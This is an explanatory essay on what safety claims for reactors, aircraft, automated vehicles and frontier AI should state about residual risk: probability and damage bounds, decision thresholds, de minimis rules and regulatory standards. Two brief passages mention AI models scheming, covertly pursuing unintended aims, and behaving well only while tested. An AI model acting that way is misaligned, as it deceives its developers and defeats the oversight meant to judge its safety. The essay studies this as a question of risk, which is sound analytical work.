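# What safety claims for high-risk technologies should state about residual risk

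## Safety, residual risk and the parts of a safety claim

Reactors, aircraft, medicines, automated cars and the most capable AI models can all do serious harm, and the people who build or license them often tell the public that they are safe. A safety claim is any statement by a developer or regulator that a technology is safe, or that its risk is at some level, whether or not the statement specifies the conditions under which this holds. None of these technologies is free of risk, so calling one safe is a claim about its residual risk, the risk that remains after every safety measure is in place. Safety claims vary greatly in how much information they contain about that risk.

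Suppose a city is deciding whether to license a fleet of driverless shuttle buses (the shuttles and their numbers are invented). If the operator says only that the shuttle is safe, a councillor can do little except trust or distrust the operator. She can do more if the operator says that the probability of a shuttle striking a pedestrian is at most one in ten million per hour of operation. If a hundred shuttles each run 4,000 hours a year, she should expect at most 0.04 strikes a year, or one every 25 years, which she can compare with the record of the city's present buses. She can also check the claim against the fleet's record. If the claim were true, the probability of two strikes in the first year would be below one in a thousand, so two strikes would give her good reason to stop believing it. An operator who had only said "safe" could respond to the same two strikes by pointing out that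 nobody had promised zero accidents.

The numerical claim also omits how badly a pedestrian would be hurt, whether the figure holds in snow, and how confident the operator is in it.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the engineering vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft safety standards. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, still treats it as an established reference. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and its severity.

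*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), a study of European rules for automated driving, uses a vehicle and a pedestrian to show how a hazard leads to harm. The danger of a collision remains latent until the vehicle fails to brake properly while a pedestrian is nearby. If nothing then prevents the collision, the pedestrian is harmed. The probability of harm depends on how often the fault occurs, how much of the time the vehicle operates where the fault could hurt someone, and how often something prevents the collision.

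In an invented example, the shuttle's brakes respond late once in 10,000 hours, a pedestrian is in its path on one in 100 of those occasions, and the back-up system fails to stop it one time in ten. The probability of harm is then 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in ten million per hour. If the same shuttle ran on a street outside a school, where a pedestrian was in its path half the time, the probability would be fifty times higher. The probability of harm depends on the setting as well as the machine, so a figure is of little help without its conditions of use.

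The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses of "risk", including an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expected value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity. The expected-value sense entered risk analysis with an American reactor study of 1975 and is now standard in many disciplines, but it doesn't distinguish a likelier small accident from a rarer large one. An accident with a yearly probability of one in 1,000 that would kill one person and an accident with a yearly probability of one in a million that would kill 1,000 both have an expected value of a thousandth of a death per year, though few towns would regard them as equivalent. ISO/IEC want those who settle on a tolerable risk to state what is acceptable for both probability and severity, and a claim that gives only the expected value cannot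 do that.

Absolute safety is the absence of risk. Lowrance, whose book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) shaped much of the later discussion, thought it unattainable because anything can cause harm under some circumstances. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety arguments for advanced AI, gives the example of a nuclear plant, which cannot perform its basic function without some chance of a radiological spill. Yet many people understand "safe" in the absolute sense. Nolte and colleagues cite the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines safety as not being in danger or at risk. EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk* describes a course where even safety practitioners held that zero risk was the legitimate goal, and the instructor could not persuade them otherwise.

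ISO/IEC say it is a misunderstanding to read "safe" as "protected from all hazards". They advise standards writers to drop "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add nothing, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". They define "safe" as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. This definition may be adequate for helmets, but it fits reactors badly, because people want to know about the risk of a meltdown even though one is unlikely. It also leaves out any hazard that nobody has yet recognised.

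### Safe in whose judgement?

The formal definition in Guide 51 is better. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. *Managing Inherent Risk* quotes close variants from two other engineering standards. The general standard for electronic safety systems has "freedom from unacceptable risk", and the one for road vehicles has "absence of unreasonable risk". Lowrance had put it more plainly, in wording that Mitcham reproduces in *Risk and Safety*: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable."

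Under all of these definitions, measurement alone cannot establish that something is safe, because somebody must also accept the risk that engineers estimate. An unchanged machine can go from safe to unsafe when expectations rise, and ISO/IEC allow for this by asking for periodic review of the tolerable level of risk. If whoever judges the risk tolerates none at all, the definition becomes one of absolute safety again, as Nolte and colleagues point out.

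Who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable varies from field to field. In Guide 51 it is society at large, which cannot give formal approval. The University of York's *Risk acceptance*, practical guidance for approving autonomous systems, assigns the decision to the bodies that approve the operation. In Germany a court made it. Rybski, in a chapter on energy law, traces the idea of a residual risk that citizens must bear to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar I* judgment of 1978, under which each citizen has to accept the remaining risk if the legal framework for nuclear energy meets the court's conditions. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* names regulators, users and developers together, which leaves open what happens when they disagree. EHS Today reports that when a speaker told a safety conference that his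 company aimed at acceptable risk, members of the audience identified the weak point by asking, "Acceptable to whom?"

Mitcham records two criticisms of Lowrance. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, writing on engineering ethics, added that the judgement has to rest on adequate knowledge, since consent from people who do not know the risk is worth little. Langdon Winner objected that safety campaigners used to have a clear goal, removing a danger, and that asking whether a risk is acceptable replaces this goal with weighing and comparing, on which there is no simple consensus. He is right that the clear goal is lost, but the danger cannot be removed from a reactor that has to contain radioactive material. The practical remedy there is to state who made the judgement and why. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Acceptable Misalignment* that the residual risk from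 autonomous robots should be limited and justified, and that its assessment should stay open to revision.

Practical safety, a working term rather than an established one, is the condition in which residual risk is too small to change a stated decision. Smith (1961), in *The Meaning of Safety as Regards Food Additives*, reports a similar definition of safety as the "practical certainty that no harm will ensue" when people use a material in a specified manner. That definition concerns how sure one can be of no harm, whereas practical safety depends on the options being compared, and therefore on the decision threshold, the probability of harm at which the best choice changes.

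It also differs from a de minimis rule, under which a decision-maker disregards risks below a certain size. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) describes such rules in American regulation as tests of whether a probability falls above or below a low threshold, such as an added cancer risk of one in a million per person. If two medicines worked equally well and cost the same, but one carried an extra cancer risk of one in two million, a doctor would still prescribe the other, even though the risk is below that threshold. Conversely, a patient who will die without an operation may go ahead with it at a risk of one in 100.

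### What a complete claim contains

In *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on how Chinese engineers should translate "safety" and "security", Zhao (2026) observes that reviewers of AI systems no longer argue only about whether a system is safe. They also argue about which claim is being made, within which system boundary, for which kind of risk, and on what evidence. The definitions above add several items to that list, including the size of the harm, the judge and the decision. A complete claim for the shuttle might look like this.

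| Part of the claim | The invented shuttle |
|---|---|
| System and conditions of use | Current vehicle and software, one fixed route, daylight, no snow, under 30 km/h |
| Harm covered | Striking a pedestrian; fires and injuries to passengers are outside the claim |
| Size of harm | At most two deaths in one accident |
| Probability and its unit | At most one in ten million per hour of operation |
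| Confidence | 95% |
| Evidence | Brake fault records, track tests, pedestrian counts on the route |
| Baseline | The buses with drivers that now serve the route |
| Judge | The city's transport authority |
| Decision served | Whether to grant a two-year licence |

It is hard to know whether any evidence could support the probability in that table. But an operator who left that line blank and filled in the others would still tell the council far more than one who only said "safe".

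Some parts of a safety claim can partly replace others. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping and the European Union's rules for automated vehicles both use a baseline. They treat a risk as unreasonable if the overall level for vehicle occupants and other road users is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte and colleagues note that neither text defines risk or safety. The comparison is easy to understand, but it gives no number until someone has decided which drivers count as competent and careful and measured how often they hurt people.

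Evidence matters because a developer who has recorded no accidents may have a safe product or one that has not been in use for long. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, states that high-stakes industries often require developers to provide affirmative evidence that risks are below an acceptable threshold.

The list can also be used to check real claims quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who presented a training method as cutting the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming here means that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The paper adds that the remaining risk may count as residual risk that the developer accepts. In that short form, the claim gives a probability without a unit. It specifies a kind of behaviour but not what harm might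 follow, how large the harm might be or which decision the figure is meant to inform. The drop is informative, but it does not establish whether the model is safe enough to release.

### Estimates and upper bounds

An estimate, such as "about one in ten million", is the claimant's best judgement of a value, and the true value may be higher or lower. An upper bound, such as "at most one in ten million", is a value that the claimant says the true value does not exceed. A probability bound is an upper bound on the chance of a harm per use, per hour, per year or over a lifetime. A damage bound is an upper bound on the size of the harm, in deaths, money or some other unit.

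An estimate of a risk can be far lower than the upper bound that can be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one in 1,000 probability of failure. If the valves fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a billion. But a single fire, or the same maintenance mistake on each valve, could disable all three. Without assuming independence, we can conclude only that the joint probability is at most one in 1,000, since all three cannot fail more often than any one of them does. That bound is a million times higher than the estimate. Mitcham, relying on a 1991 book by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, writes that risk assessments are usually wrong by four to six orders of magnitude, and that most of them underestimate the risk. This figure is old and sweeping, but the valve example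 shows how an error of that size can arise.

A bound also needs a level of confidence. Suppose a component runs for 700,000 hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant. That record supports an upper bound of about one failure per million hours with 50% confidence, or about one per 230,000 hours with 95% confidence. Both bounds are correct, so a claimant who leaves out the confidence level can pick whichever sounds better.

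Even specialists can mistake a limit on a probability for a forecast of events. NASA once required that the probability of losing a spacecraft's crew be no higher than 1 in 10,000 per mission. EHS Today quotes a conference paper in which D. F. Kip Mikula took this to mean that "only one casualty will occur" over 10,000 missions. If every mission independently carried exactly that probability, the chance of no loss in 10,000 missions would be about 37%, of exactly one loss also about 37%, and of two or more about 26%. Even a single loss would usually mean several deaths.

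Some AI researchers want a machine to calculate bounds on risk as it runs. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that ordinary tests are spot checks, and that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. He proposes estimating, for each context, an upper bound on the probability that the system violates a given safety specification, and rejecting queries or answers that look too risky. This is a research aim, and the protection would depend partly on how complete the specification is, because the bound doesn't cover harms left out of it.

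People who accept these definitions can still disagree about how much of the list a public claim must include. On one view, a developer may call a technology safe once its residual risk is too small to change the decision at hand. Many regulators prefer to set a standard of acceptable risk, which in aviation includes a numerical target, and call a technology safe when it meets that standard. Others would use graded words and support them with a safety case, which is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The most demanding position is that a claim should state both a probability bound and a damage bound, so that anyone can check it against what later happens.

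## The case for calling a technology safe when its remaining risk changes no decision

The case for practical safety starts from the everyday use of "safe" to answer the question of what to do. Someone who asks whether the ice on a lake is safe usually wants to know whether to walk across it or take the road around. The exact probability of falling through matters to her only if it might be high enough to make her take the road.

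Absolute safety is unattainable, so regulators have to decide how much assurance is enough. For food additives, American regulators typically limit exposure to a hundredth of the dose that caused no observed harm in animals. Adler quotes the toxicologist Joseph Rodricks, who notes that dividing that dose by 200, 500 or 1,000 would give still more assurance. Regulators can sensibly stop when more assurance would not lead anyone to act differently.

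Going further also has drawbacks. People may reduce their exposure to an uncertain risk by increasing their exposure to a known one, according to a chapter on risk regulation from the National Academies Press. A commuter who drives herself because she is worried about a driverless shuttle could easily end up in more danger. Caution can also waste effort even when it does no harm. Decision theorists value information by the better choices it leads to, so a study has no value to someone who would make the same choice whatever the result. The same study might be valuable to an insurer who has to set a premium.

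### Where the choice changes

Let B be the amount by which an option beats the next best one if nothing goes wrong, and let D be the cost of the harm if it happens, both in dollars. If the harm has probability p, the option's expected advantage is B − pD. This is positive while pD is less than B and negative once pD exceeds B, so the best choice changes at the decision threshold

p* = B/D.

If the next best option carries some of the same danger, p is the difference between the two probabilities.

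Suppose a passenger values a ride on the shuttle at $10 more than her next best way to work. The only harm she considers is her own death in a crash, which she counts as a $10 million loss. Her threshold is 10/10,000,000, or one in a million. The operator claims that the probability of a fatal crash is at most one in a hundred million per ride. If that is true, the shuttle is practically safe for her, because the risk costs her at most 10 cents per ride on average and the ride is still at least $9.90 better than the alternative.

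Economists estimate the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay at most $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death puts that value at $10 million. The figure makes sense only for small probabilities, and the same person would not agree to die for $10 million.

The passenger doesn't need to know the actual probability, only an upper bound on pD that is below B. She would board whether the probability was one in 200 million, for an expected cost of five cents a ride, or one in 50 billion, for a fiftieth of a cent. She can get the bound she needs by multiplying an upper bound on p by an upper bound on D. If several kinds of accident are possible, she has to add up their expected costs. For example, if the shuttle might also injure her, with a probability of at most one in 100,000 and a cost of at most $50,000, that adds 50 cents to the bound and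 brings the total to 60 cents.

The operator's bound on fatal crashes is a hundred times lower than her threshold, so the conclusion holds even if people disagree considerably about values. Leaving injuries aside, she could value her life at up to $1 billion, or the ride at as little as 10 cents, and still have no reason to refuse. Adler uses $6 million for a life in one worked example, which would raise her threshold to one in 600,000.

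Some philosophers would set a stricter test when one person imposes a risk on another. Adler discusses David McCarthy's view that imposing any risk of death infringes the victim's rights, although large enough benefits can justify it. Adler expresses this as a requirement that the benefits exceed the expected cost of the deaths by some multiple m greater than one, which lowers the threshold to B/(mD). In his example, a polluting process saves $70 million a year but causes ten more deaths than a cleaner one, and those deaths are valued at $60 million. Adler is sure that m is higher than 7/6, which rules the process out. But he finds it plausible that m is below 700/6, or about 117, in which case the same savings would justify a process that caused a hundredth as many deaths. For the shuttle, an m of 10 would give a threshold of one in ten million, which is still well above the operator's bound.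 An m of 100 would lower the threshold to the bound itself.

### From negligible probabilities to de minimis rules

Early writers looked for a probability so small that anybody could ignore it. The French naturalist Buffon, in an essay on moral arithmetic of 1777, put it at one in 10,000. Mortality tables gave a man of 56 roughly that chance of dying within the next 24 hours, and since such men did not fear dying that day, Buffon concluded that a sensible person treats a chance of that size as zero. The mathematician Émile Borel, in *Les probabilités et la vie* (1943), varied the cut-off with scale, setting it at one in a million for an individual's affairs and one in 10<sup>15</sup> for events on the scale of the whole earth.

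Buffon's men may have ignored the risk because they could do nothing about it. Many of them would have taken a cheap pill that removed it. If a life is valued at $10 million, escaping a one-in-10,000 chance of death is worth $1,000.

Cyril Comar, a radiation biologist, allowed for this when he proposed a de minimis rule in a 1979 editorial for *Science*. He wanted regulators to eliminate any risk that brought no benefit or was easy to avoid, along with any risk above about one in 10,000 per year without clearly overriding benefits. They could ignore other risks below about one in 100,000 per year for the time being, and should study those in between. The exception for easily avoided risks is important because it covers cases where B, and therefore the threshold B/D, is close to zero.

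In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg based his cut-off on natural levels of exposure. He and Howard Adler had argued in 1978 that people need not worry about a man-made exposure that is small compared with a natural one that humans have survived. For radiation, Adler suggested setting the cut-off at the standard deviation of the natural background, about 20 millirem a year. Weinberg admitted that any such level would be somewhat arbitrary, but he thought that without one the arguments would never end, because nobody could determine the effect of so small a dose.

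*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) rejects both of Weinberg's grounds, following earlier work by the philosopher Martin Peterson. Some natural risks are serious, such as radon, a radioactive gas that collects in buildings. And whether anyone can detect an effect depends on the background risk as well as the added risk. Doctors can identify a substance's victims if it raises the probability of death from almost zero to 0.5%, but they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation if it raises the probability from 10% to 10.5%, though the added risk is the same.

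Peterson also asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one that is a thousandth of a percent higher. This is a good objection to a fixed number but not to a threshold of B/D, because the two options are equally good at that threshold and a wrong choice close to it makes little difference. If the shuttle's risk were a thousandth of a percent above one in a million, a passenger who boarded would be worse off by a hundredth of a cent.

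American regulators use cut-offs in many places besides the one-in-a-million test for cancer. Adler describes how the Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees for the 100-year flood, the level that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. The designers ignore higher floods. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one higher flood is about 26%. A homeowner who would lose $200,000 in such a flood faces an expected loss of $2,000 a year, which is enough to affect whether she buys insurance or lives there.

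Adler doubts that a rule for ignoring outcomes below some probability cut-off suits a fully rational decision-maker. Such a person would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and would have no reason to change method when the probability was small. Ignoring an outcome may give nearly the right answer most of the time, but for any outcome and any cut-off, however low, there is some choice in which ignoring it leads to the wrong decision.

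The remaining defence is that analysis takes effort. Analysts cannot consider all of the infinitely many curves that might relate a dose to its effect. Adler accepts that this may justify some de minimis rules, but says nobody has worked out which ones. The obvious method is to compare a shortcut's errors with the effort it saves, but that requires the full calculation the shortcut was meant to avoid. Aven and Seif nonetheless defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

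Practical safety avoids much of this criticism because the decision itself sets the threshold, so applying it leads to the same choice as the full calculation. It can also save effort, because a developer does the laborious work of bounding the risk once, and each user then only has to compare that bound with her own threshold.

The label "safe" causes problems when it is carried over to a decision it wasn't meant for. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish accepting a risk after weighing it from ignoring it, which means leaving it out of the deliberation. They imagine a committee choosing between two playground paints that are alike except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. As with the two equally effective medicines, ignoring the small extra risk would hide a good reason to choose the other paint. In that choice B is zero, so the threshold is zero and the riskier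 paint is not practically safe. The same paint may well be practically safe for a parent deciding whether to let a child use the playground. If the supplier prints only "safe" on the tin, the committee can't tell which decision the label applies to.

### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how finely people describe what could go wrong. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, retell an example about a house with a one in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, which could be either of two types, each with a one in 20,000 chance. Suppose the owner ignores every risk below one in 15,000. He may ignore both types if he lists them separately, but he has to consider asbestos if he lists it as a single risk, even though the danger is the same. With a long enough list,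 he could divide any danger into parts that fall below any cut-off.

People can also divide a risk by place. In their earlier paper, Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that if every district ignores a risk because it is tiny for that district, the country may ignore something that is almost certain to kill somebody. Applying the cut-off to expected cost instead of probability, as the risk analyst Fiksel proposed, does not solve the problem, because an owner can divide expected costs just as easily.

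The test that compares pD with B survives this objection because it counts every part of the risk. Each type of asbestos contributes D/20,000 to the expected cost, and the total is D/10,000 however the owner lists them. But this works only if the claimant compares the total with B. Suppose the shuttle's engineers find 200 separate faults that could kill a passenger, and show that each has a probability of at most one in a hundred million per ride, a hundredth of the passenger's threshold. Together the faults could reach one in 500,000, twice the threshold, and the expected cost could be $20 for a ride worth $10. The engineers could truthfully call every fault negligible, and the ride might still be a bad choice. A claim of practical safety therefore has to cover all the harms that bear on the decision.

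### Abnormal outcomes

Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* argues for a cut-off that does not use probability. Building on an account of risk in *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020), Smith ranks outcomes by how abnormal they would be, meaning how much special explanation they would need. If a bus ride takes longer than its normal 20 minutes, there must be an explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks, but a poker player can lose to a better hand through bad luck alone. Smith allows a decision-maker to ignore outcomes above a chosen level of abnormality and weigh the rest by their probability, or to ignore nothing.

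On this theory, dividing a risk into smaller risks does not make it disappear. Finding one type of asbestos or the other needs only as much explanation as finding the less abnormal type, so an owner who has to consider asbestos has to consider at least one type. Adding tickets to a lottery does not let anyone ignore its result either, because some ticket must win and no particular winner calls for a special explanation.

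Lundgren and Stefánsson object that an abnormal outcome may still be worth guarding against. Addison's disease, a hormone disorder, is abnormal, but it can kill and is fairly cheap to treat. They add that the most abnormal outcomes are sometimes the worst. An extreme level of radon is more abnormal than a moderate one and does more harm, so a cut-off might remove the cases people most need to consider. The playground paint is also a problem for this theory if the children's condition is abnormal enough.

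Smith concedes that when two options tie after the decision-maker has set aside abnormal outcomes, she could break the tie by counting every outcome, and so choose the safer paint. This works only for exact ties. If the riskier paint were a cent cheaper, Smith's rule would permit the committee to buy it, whereas if the committee compared pD with B, it would weigh that cent against the risk of cancer.

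Smith replies that abnormality in the disease and radon cases depends on the evidence. If a builder knows only that materials release little radon on average, a high level would need no special explanation, and he should not ignore the possibility. If the materials had passed thorough tests, a high level would need explaining, and he might be entitled to ignore the possibility.

This reply makes the theory hard to apply to engineered systems. A meltdown in a well-tested reactor would need a great deal of explanation, because the pumps, the back-up power and the operators might all have to fail. The same is true of most accidents that safety engineers study. If thorough testing entitles people to ignore any accident that would then need a special explanation, they could ignore nearly all of these accidents without asking how probable they are. Smith can set a higher cut-off for how much explanation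 an accident must need before people may ignore it, so that they must still consider meltdowns. But Lundgren and Stefánsson reasonably complain that a cut-off chosen case by case gives a decision-maker little help.

Degrees of abnormality don't add together, either. The chance that at least one of the shuttle's 200 faults occurs may be far greater than the chance of any single fault, but the occurrence of at least one is only as normal as the most normal fault on the list. This is a serious limitation of the theory for a machine with thousands of parts. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson criticise the theory on the ground that risks add up. In *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, Smith (2026) argues that a different reading of the theory can avoid their criticisms "to an extent".

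Smith has a strong example against counting every possible harm. A shopper is choosing between two grocery shops, and the road to one of them passes some diplomatic buildings. Taking that road slightly raises the chance that he will hit the car of an envoy travelling to urgent talks and so set off a nuclear war. If the war would kill eight billion people, at $10 million each, D is $80 quadrillion. For a saving of $10 on groceries, the threshold is about one in eight quadrillion. The shopper could never show that the extra risk is below that, so he could never call the road practically safe. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore the risk of war, and most shoppers would agree.

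A shopper need not worry about this because nothing in particular connects his errand with a war. But developers whose product could kill millions of people through a known mechanism have to say how large the damage, D, could be, because without a limit on D even a very low probability does not settle the choice.

### Checking somebody else's claim

An operator who calls the shuttle practically safe has compared the expected loss, pD, with the benefit, B, using values of D and B that the operator chose. The benefit depends heavily on the alternative. The shuttle may be worth $40 more to a passenger than a two-hour walk, but only five cents more than a bus that leaves five minutes later. An operator who wants to call the shuttle "safe" has a motive to compare it with the walk.

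If the operator publishes the bound of one in a hundred million per ride, each passenger can put in her own figures.

| Passenger | B | D | Threshold p* | Does the bound settle the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original commuter | $10 | $10 million | 1 in 1 million | Yes |
| A commuter who would otherwise walk | $40 | $10 million | 1 in 250,000 | Yes |
| A parent sending a child, whose life she values at $100 million | $10 | $100 million | 1 in 10 million | Yes |
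| A commuter with a bus five minutes later | $0.05 | $10 million | 1 in 200 million | No |

The commuter who has a bus available doesn't have to refuse the shuttle, because the true probability may be well below the bound. But she knows that the claim isn't enough to settle her choice, and she can ask for better evidence or take the bus.

None of the four could do this if the operator had said only "practically safe". If the operator added that the claim assumed a benefit of $10 and a loss of $10 million, the passengers could work out that the probability must be below one in a million. This bound is a hundred times looser than the one the operator had. It would be enough for the first two commuters, but the parent, whose threshold is one in ten million, could not tell whether to put her child on board.

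## The case for regulators' standards of acceptable risk

A passenger who knows the operator's bound on the risk can compare the shuttle with her next best option and take the bus if she prefers. Someone who lives five miles from a reactor has no such choice unless she moves, and her neighbours get the same reactor regardless of how much each of them wants its electricity. One decision has to serve all of them, and the case for regulators' standards is that a public body should make it, under a law that describes the acceptable level of risk in words and leaves most of the numbers to guidance that the body can revise.

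Deciding whether a risk is acceptable involves fairness as well as expected losses and benefits. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a paper on British practice, treats safety as something people balance against benefits they would otherwise forgo, but it also takes account of risks that offend society's sense of equity and fairness. Suppose a plant saves a million customers $20 a year each, and gives 1,000 neighbours an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year against a benefit of $20 million. The plant easily passes a cost-benefit test, yet the neighbours bear all of the danger and get almost none of the savings. Whether that is fair is a political question, and a regulator, unlike the operator, has to defend its answer to voters and courts.

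One argument for defining acceptable risk in law with words rather than a number is that an agency can revise its guidance when the evidence changes, while a legislature may take decades to amend a statute. Another is that a numerical limit can be more precise than the estimates it is applied to. If analysts can estimate a plant's accident rate only to within a factor of ten, a binding limit of one in 10,000 a year would force the regulator to license a plant estimated at 0.9 in 10,000 and refuse one at 1.1, though nobody could tell the two apart. Applicants would also have a strong reason to adjust their assumptions until their estimate fell below the limit. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar concern about rigidity when it revised its reactor safety policy in the late 1990s. The commissioners told their staff not to include "too many quantitative guidelines", which would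 make the policy "overly prescriptive" (NRC, 1999).

The main standards for older technologies follow this pattern to different degrees.

| Field | Key wording | Who judges | Probability | Size of harm | Does a number bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | "adequate protection" | NRC | None in the statute; safety goals in a policy statement | Risk to an average neighbour; no limit on total deaths | Dose limits bind, safety goals do not |
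| International reactor standards | "practically eliminated" | National regulators | "Extremely unlikely" | Early or large radioactive release, defined in words | No |
| Airliner systems | "extremely improbable" | Aviation authorities | About one in a billion per flight hour, in guidance | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | No, the words bind |
| Automated vehicles in the EU | No "unreasonable" risk | Approval authorities | One death in ten million hours, as an indication | Deaths, with no limit per crash | No |
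| US medical devices | "reasonable assurance" of safety | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | None | None | No |
| US food additives | "reasonable certainty" of no harm | FDA | None, but a ban on additives that cause cancer | None | The cancer ban binds |
| UK workplaces | "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Employer, then inspectors and courts | Three bands, in guidance | A frequency for accidents that kill 50 or more | No |

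### Adequate protection and the reactor safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes a reactor licence depend on "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress never defined "adequate". In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when demanding anything more. The court also said that adequate protection would almost certainly not mean zero risk.

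A year earlier, the NRC had described its target level of risk in a policy statement. It wanted reactors to add no significant risk to individuals' life and health, and it set two numerical objectives to make this more specific. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. At the death rates the NRC has used, these come to annual risks of about one in two million for prompt death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

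A neighbour can read these goals as a claim of practical safety. If she values her life at $10 million, the two risks cost her at most $5 and $20 a year, and few people would move house to save $25 a year. The goals are less useful to a government deciding whether to build the plant, because they limit the average person's risk and not the total. If everyone within ten miles bore the full cancer risk the goal allows, a plant with 3,000 people in that area would cause 0.006 expected deaths a year and a plant with 300,000 would cause 0.6, yet both would meet the goal. The goals also leave out the cost of abandoning contaminated land. Because they are fractions of other risks, they would permit twice as much danger from reactors in a country where twice as many people died in road accidents and falls.

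The safety goals do not determine whether a plant gets a licence. A later NRC memorandum describes them as "goals" and not limits under Commission policy, so a plant can miss one and still provide adequate protection. When an operator says that a plant meets the legal standard, the public therefore cannot assume that it also meets the goals.

The NRC again kept probabilities out of the binding text when it wrote Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors that took effect in April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the two main criteria. The dose to a person at the edge of the site may not exceed 25 rem over two hours in the accidents that a design must withstand. The applicant must show an appropriate level of safety for other accidents, using risk measures "acceptable to the NRC". The applicant proposes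 these measures and their targets. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC has said that the targets "do not constitute a real-time requirement".

So the binding numerical limits in American nuclear law are mainly limits on dose. One practical reason is that doses can be measured or calculated. A worker's badge shows whether her dose has exceeded the annual limit, and engineers can calculate the dose from a specified accident without deciding how likely that accident is. An inspector cannot measure whether the chance of a meltdown is one in 10,000 a year or one in 5,000.

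The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose standards many countries build into their own law, comes closer to addressing the worst accidents directly. Under its design requirements, designers must have "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could lead to an early or a large radioactive release. A release is early if it needs protective measures outside the site, such as evacuation, that are unlikely to work fully in time, and large if limited measures of this kind could not deal with it. Designers can meet the requirement by making the sequence physically impossible or by showing with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

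Unlike most of the other standards, this wording ties the size of the harm to what emergency services can cope with, and it requires confidence as well as a low probability. Under the agency's guidance, a designer can't claim practical elimination merely because a calculated probability falls below some general cut-off. The phrase could still mislead a resident who hears that a large release has been "practically eliminated" and thinks it can't happen. That is true of some accident sequences, but for others the designers have only a strong argument that a large release won't happen.

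### Extremely improbable failures and unreasonable risks

Aviation rules set the binding standard in words, and guidance explains it with a number. European and American rules for large aircraft require that any failure with catastrophic effects, meaning several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The training firm Sassofia (2024), summarising the European guidance, defines this as a failure so unlikely that nobody anticipates it during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. The corresponding number is an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. European regulators describe the figures as "aids to engineering judgment". The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* likewise treats the calculation of an average probability per flight hour as a matter for guidance.

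The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a calculation in the European guidance. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these due to failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators therefore set a ceiling of one in ten million per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per hour.

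As with the shuttle's 200 faults, the risks allowed for each failure add up. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours in all. A failure with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour would be expected 0.09 times over the life of that fleet, which fits the words "not anticipated" quite well. If all 100 possible failures were at that limit, nine catastrophes would be expected. A well-designed airliner should do better, since few of its possible failures will be right at the limit.

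The limit for all system failures together is one in ten million per flight hour. For a passenger who values their life at $10 million, that risk is equivalent to losing $1 for each hour in the air, so an aircraft that meets the standard is still practically safe from system failures for nearly anyone with a reason to fly. Pilot error and bad weather add to this risk. Whether anyone can demonstrate a probability of one in a billion is a separate question. Regulators evidently don't want to rely only on such a demonstration, because they also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable.

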